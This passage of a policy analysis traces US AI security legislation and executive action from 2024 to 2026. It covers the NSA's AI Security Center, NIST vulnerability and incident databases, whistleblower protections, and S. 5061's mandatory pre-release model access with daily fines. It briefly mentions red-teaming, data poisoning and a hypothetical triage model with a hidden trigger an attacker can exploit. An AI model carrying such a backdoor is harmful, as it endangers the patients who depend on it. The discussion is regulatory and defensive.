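Three days earlier, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), had given the NSA a more powerful role. The agency's director uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license. The White House completed the framework by early August,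 according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part. The order does not mention the Center, so it is unclear how much of this testing the Center does.

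The unit has also changed its public name. Its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, seems to be an older text with "SI" substituted for "AI," since it refers to the NSA's decades of expertise in super intelligence. The page defines the Center's subject as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." These verbs correspond to data poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, respectively.

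### The NSA as host

The argument for the NSA is that it has intelligence, facilities and staff that a civilian agency could not easily acquire. Because it spies on foreign governments, it may learn which American models they are trying to steal and how. It can test models on classified networks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, argues that no other federal agency has the skills and personnel to red-team the best models (attack them to find their weaknesses). VandeHei also reports that at least three AI companies told the NSA and NIST's testing unit about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that this stayed secret for months. Companies would probably be less willing to share such findings with an agency with no experience of keeping secrets.

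Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. But he also wanted the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to have a role, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

One drawback is that outsiders cannot check the NSA's results. In June 2026 Warner said that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Defense One (2026) reported that a US official then told *The Economist*'s defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. Few other agencies could have run such an exercise, but the public was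 left with two conflicting accounts of what it had shown, one of them from a senator who oversees the NSA.

Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to the 2026 order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. A second opinion seems worth the extra time this would take. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime." He nonetheless considers the government's recent handling of AI and encryption smart and proactive.

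Researchers also have reason to be cautious because the NSA breaks into other countries' systems. If a visiting team discovered a new way to manipulate AI models, the agency might want to use it before anyone fixed it. The agency's history adds to the concern, since NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its cryptographic standards after news reports in 2013 that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. The bill's limits on censorship would have given researchers some protection, but the NSA itself would have applied them.

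The overlap with NIST has grown since 2024. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At the time, according to the same article, the White House was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before governments used them. Some duplication is useful, because two teams may find different flaws. But a developer could face two sets of requests for the same model, and the agencies might not see each other's results. NIST is not necessarily more open, either. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

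The NSA is well suited to protecting classified systems and warning companies about theft, work that often requires secrecy. It is less suited to hosting university researchers, who need to publish and may have foreign colleagues who cannot enter its facilities. NIST could have run the test-bed, with the NSA providing intelligence and classified space when a project needed them, but Section 6504 removed the test-bed from the NSA's duties without assigning it to anyone else.

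## Who supported the bill, and what happened to it in Congress

Three organizations endorsed S. 4230 in the press release from Senator Mark Warner's office announcing the bill: IBM; the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies; and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored much stricter regulation of AI. Sponsors choose whom to quote in a release, so this one doesn't show how much opposition there was.

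Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, liked that the bill built on existing voluntary arrangements and would coordinate the work of several agencies. Padilla also urged Congress to provide adequate funding for that work, which the bill lacked. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, praised the voluntary standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, the cooperation on supply-chain risks and the NSA's Center. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, cared most about the incident database. Green-Lowe said that AI security was too big a task for any one company and that it was "high time" developers started sharing what they knew.

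Both industry and its critics had reason to support the bill. It would have cost companies nothing, and a public record of AI failures might later have supplied evidence for stricter rules. Commentators not quoted in the release focused on practical problems. The law firm Benesch pointed to the breadth of the incident definitions, and Warminsky pointed to the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

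Despite the endorsements, the bill never left committee. LegiScan's *US SB4230* (2024) lists only one action, the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 May 2024, the day Warner and Tillis introduced the bill. It lapsed in January 2025, when that two-year Congress ended. By then a reduced version of the NSA Center had become law through the annual defense bill.

### Two House bills on the same day

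On 20 September 2024, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced two bills that drew on S. 4230. One of them, H.R. 9737, had the same title and nearly the same text, with the main difference being that it protected whistleblowers. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsored H.R. 9737.

The text in AGORA would have improved on S. 4230 by protecting workers who report incidents. It allows current and former employees and contractors to report to NIST, and bars employers from firing, demoting, harassing or blacklisting them for doing so, or requiring them to ask permission first. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and sue in federal court if the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days. In the hospital example, a nurse who saw the triage model put a man with chest pain last could have told NIST even if the hospital wanted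 to keep quiet.

The addition may have made the bill harder to pass. According to the official record, the House sent H.R. 9737 to four committees: Science, Homeland Security, Intelligence, and Education and the Workforce, the last presumably because of the employment provisions. The bill then stalled.

Ross's other bill, H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), was much narrower and went only to the Science Committee. Beyer co-sponsored it, as did Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. The bill kept the instruction to update the NVD for AI flaws and to find another procedure for flaws that did not fit. It left out the CVE program, the supply-chain process and the NSA Center. It would have required NIST to act only if Congress provided the money.

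H.R. 9720 also replaced the incident database with a study. NIST would have brought together companies, academics, civil society groups and other agencies to "consider the development of a process" for voluntary reporting. They would have worked on common definitions and assessed whether tracking incidents was useful enough to justify the cost. NIST would have had three years from enactment to report to Congress, whereas under S. 4230 the database itself was due after one year.

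H.R. 9720 was the narrower bill overall, but it defined vulnerabilities more broadly. S. 4230 counted a weakness as a vulnerability only if a third party could exploit it, while H.R. 9720 also included weaknesses that somebody might trigger by accident. The triage model that ranks older women with heart attacks too low could arguably have qualified under H.R. 9720, since a nurse triggers the error by entering an ordinary patient's notes. The NVD might then have listed a flaw that S. 4230 would have left to the incident database.

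The Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote, with no recorded count, on 25 September 2024, five days after it was introduced. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reported that Ross acknowledged the NVD's "significant funding and scaling challenges" and said committee members were looking for ways to get NIST the money. Obernolte argued that AI systems were less predictable and less well understood than other software.

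Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported the bill but wanted Congress to define terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident." The Supreme Court had recently ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and he did not want to leave the meaning to officials. He also wanted to exclude standards bodies from China and other adversaries from the consultations. The complaint about definitions was fair, but it mattered less here than in most laws because the study was meant to work out the definitions and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement power.

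Obernolte hoped the full House would vote on H.R. 9720 later that year, but the bill lapsed along with the others.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

In 2026, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, revived the bill by including it in their American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bipartisan bills, according to the office of Rep. Deborah Ross. By June, Ross was also advancing a rewritten version as a separate bill, H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act.

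The new title reflects a change in substance. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which the House Science Committee adopted, defines an AI *flaw* as anything about how a system is set up or behaves that makes it possible to break an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not involve malicious intent or cause harm. Both of the triage model's defects would count. The hidden trigger lets an attacker push a patient to the bottom of the list, and the poor ranking of older women violates the hospital's policy, written or not, of treating the most urgent cases first.

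This avoids the awkward boundary in S. 4230, under which a weakness's place in the flaw lists depended on the presence of an attacker. But it is vague, because the text does not specify whose implicit policy matters, and the developer, the hospital and the patients may disagree about what the model should do. A chatbot that is rude to customers could also count as flawed. NIST would therefore need a good way to separate serious reports from trivial ones, and the bill directs it to support methods for measuring severity.

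NIST would have to develop a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution maintain it. Incidents would still only be studied, with a report due within three years. The lack of an incident database matters less than it did in 2024, because under the wider definition a hospital could report the model's tendency to underrate heart attacks as a flaw. But the entry would not necessarily show how often the error had occurred, or in how many hospitals.

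The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Funding remained a problem, because the bill authorizes no money for the program. At the same meeting, the committee also had trouble settling the budget of another part of NIST, its AI testing center (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a separate bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress had given the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

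None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Warner's stricter bill

Warner introduced S. 5061, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, on 21 July 2026, this time without Tillis. It was part of a package on data centers, jobs and national security that his office presented in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign that year.

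The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) has the same official title as S. 4230 and reuses much of its text, including the one-year deadline for a public incident database. It also fixes several of S. 4230's definitions. An incident must now "materially" increase a risk, and NIST would have 180 days to publish examples of what that means. Extracting information from a model counts as a security incident only if it is unauthorized, so a developer's decision to release a model to the public no longer appears to count as one. The new bill uses the definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2020. But it drops psychological harm from the definition of a safety incident.

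S. 5061 would give companies more protection when they report incidents. It exempts their reports from public-records law and requires NIST to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Read literally, the exemption could stop NIST from publishing the anonymous entries that the same section calls for, although that is surely not the intention. The bill also shields some companies from lawsuits, but only for sharing information under its separate provisions on foreign threats and supply chains. A hospital that reported a dangerous triage model would not be shielded, and the nurse would not get the protection against retaliation that H.R. 9737 would provide.

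Other changes reflect how much the problem had shifted since 2024. NIST would have to plan a reform of the NVD to handle the many software flaws that AI now finds, and begin using AI to describe them. The supply-chain process would focus on theft and sabotage by foreign adversaries, and would no longer cover remote data labelers or sensitive personal data.

S. 5061 also addresses the worry that the NSA, as a host for researchers, might keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use. Federal agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The bill would give participating agencies 90 days to evaluate whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems. If it could not, and they judged that such flaws merited review, they would have 30 more days to create a process that could. This would give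 other agencies a say in whether to disclose a flaw, but it would not guarantee disclosure.

| | S. 4230 (2024) | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9333 (2026) | S. 5061 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of AI flaws | Update the NVD | Update the NVD, if funded | New database, or changes to an existing one | Update the NVD |
| Update to the CVE program | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Public incident database | Yes | Study only | Study only | Yes |
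| NSA test-bed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duties for AI developers | None | None | None | Register frontier models and give the NSA access |
| Progress in Congress | Referred to committee | Approved by committee | Approved by committee | Referred to committee |

### Access without approval

The biggest difference from S. 4230 is that S. 5061 would place duties on companies. At least 21 days before releasing a *frontier model*, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to it, including its weights (the numbers produced in training that make the model work) and the software needed to run it. The developer would also have to enter the model in a new NIST registry.

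The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than the computing power used to train it. A model qualifies if it performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the tests for whether a model qualifies. Its members would include people chosen by NIST, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, CISA and the NSA, and outside experts, some from AI companies. The Board would not have to meet until 120 days after the bill became law, but the duty to give access would take effect immediately, so for the first few months developers would have to guess which of their models it covered.

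While the NSA had the model, operators of critical infrastructure could use a restored test-bed to see how it might affect their systems. A bank, for example, could check whether a new model can break into its payment software, then fix any weakness before criminals get the same model. Independent experts could use the test-bed too. The 2024 version offered them proprietary models only with the vendor's consent, but the new test-bed provision omits that condition. The bill would still have the NSA use computing resources from President Biden's rescinded 2023 order.

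The government could not stop a release. The NSA would share security guidance with the developer, who could ignore it. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), describes the arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a regional power grid, the developer could still legally release the model unchanged on the 22nd day, although it would then have to explain to customers, and perhaps to a court, why it had disregarded the warning.

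Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed seven weeks earlier, relies on voluntary access and covers only models with strong hacking abilities. S. 5061 could also cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen. Under the order, the NSA's director alone sets the classified standard, whereas the Board would give other agencies and outside experts a part in setting it. Neither scheme requires the government's approval. The practical difference is that a developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order but could be fined at least $100,000 a day under S. 5061.

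The penalty clause is badly written. The fine accrues for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, so developers must obtain the guidance even though they need not follow it. The bill sets no time limit for the NSA to produce the guidance, and a developer who had missed the deadline could keep paying until it did. Before bringing a case, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer could not withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies. The fine also applies only to developers who fail to give access, so one who only failed to register would not owe it.

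King & Spalding also points out that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days, how a company could dispute the results, or how its staff would take part in a classified review. The Board could also change its tests over time, so a developer might not know until late in a project whether its model was covered. The firm advises developers to prepare for the secure transfer of sensitive files. The NSA would hold the weights of the most capable models from several competing companies, which would make it an attractive target for spies, but S. 5061 has no rules on how the agency should store the files or when it must delete them.

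Even so, mandatory access seems a sensible minimum if the government believes that some models are dangerous enough to test before release. A voluntary scheme works least well with developers who have the most to hide. But a law with daily fines needs to be drafted far more precisely than the 2024 bill did, and S. 5061 is not yet precise enough.

It has also attracted little visible support in the Senate. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, as S. 4230 had, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). In August, AIP's tracker entry, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors and no action after introduction. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

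On 24 September, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Warner planned to take a faster route by seeking unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to pass a bill without a committee vote if no senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," Warner told reporters that day, quoted in Belmore (2026), *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. A Republican objection blocked the bill, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

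H.R. 9333 and S. 5061 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.
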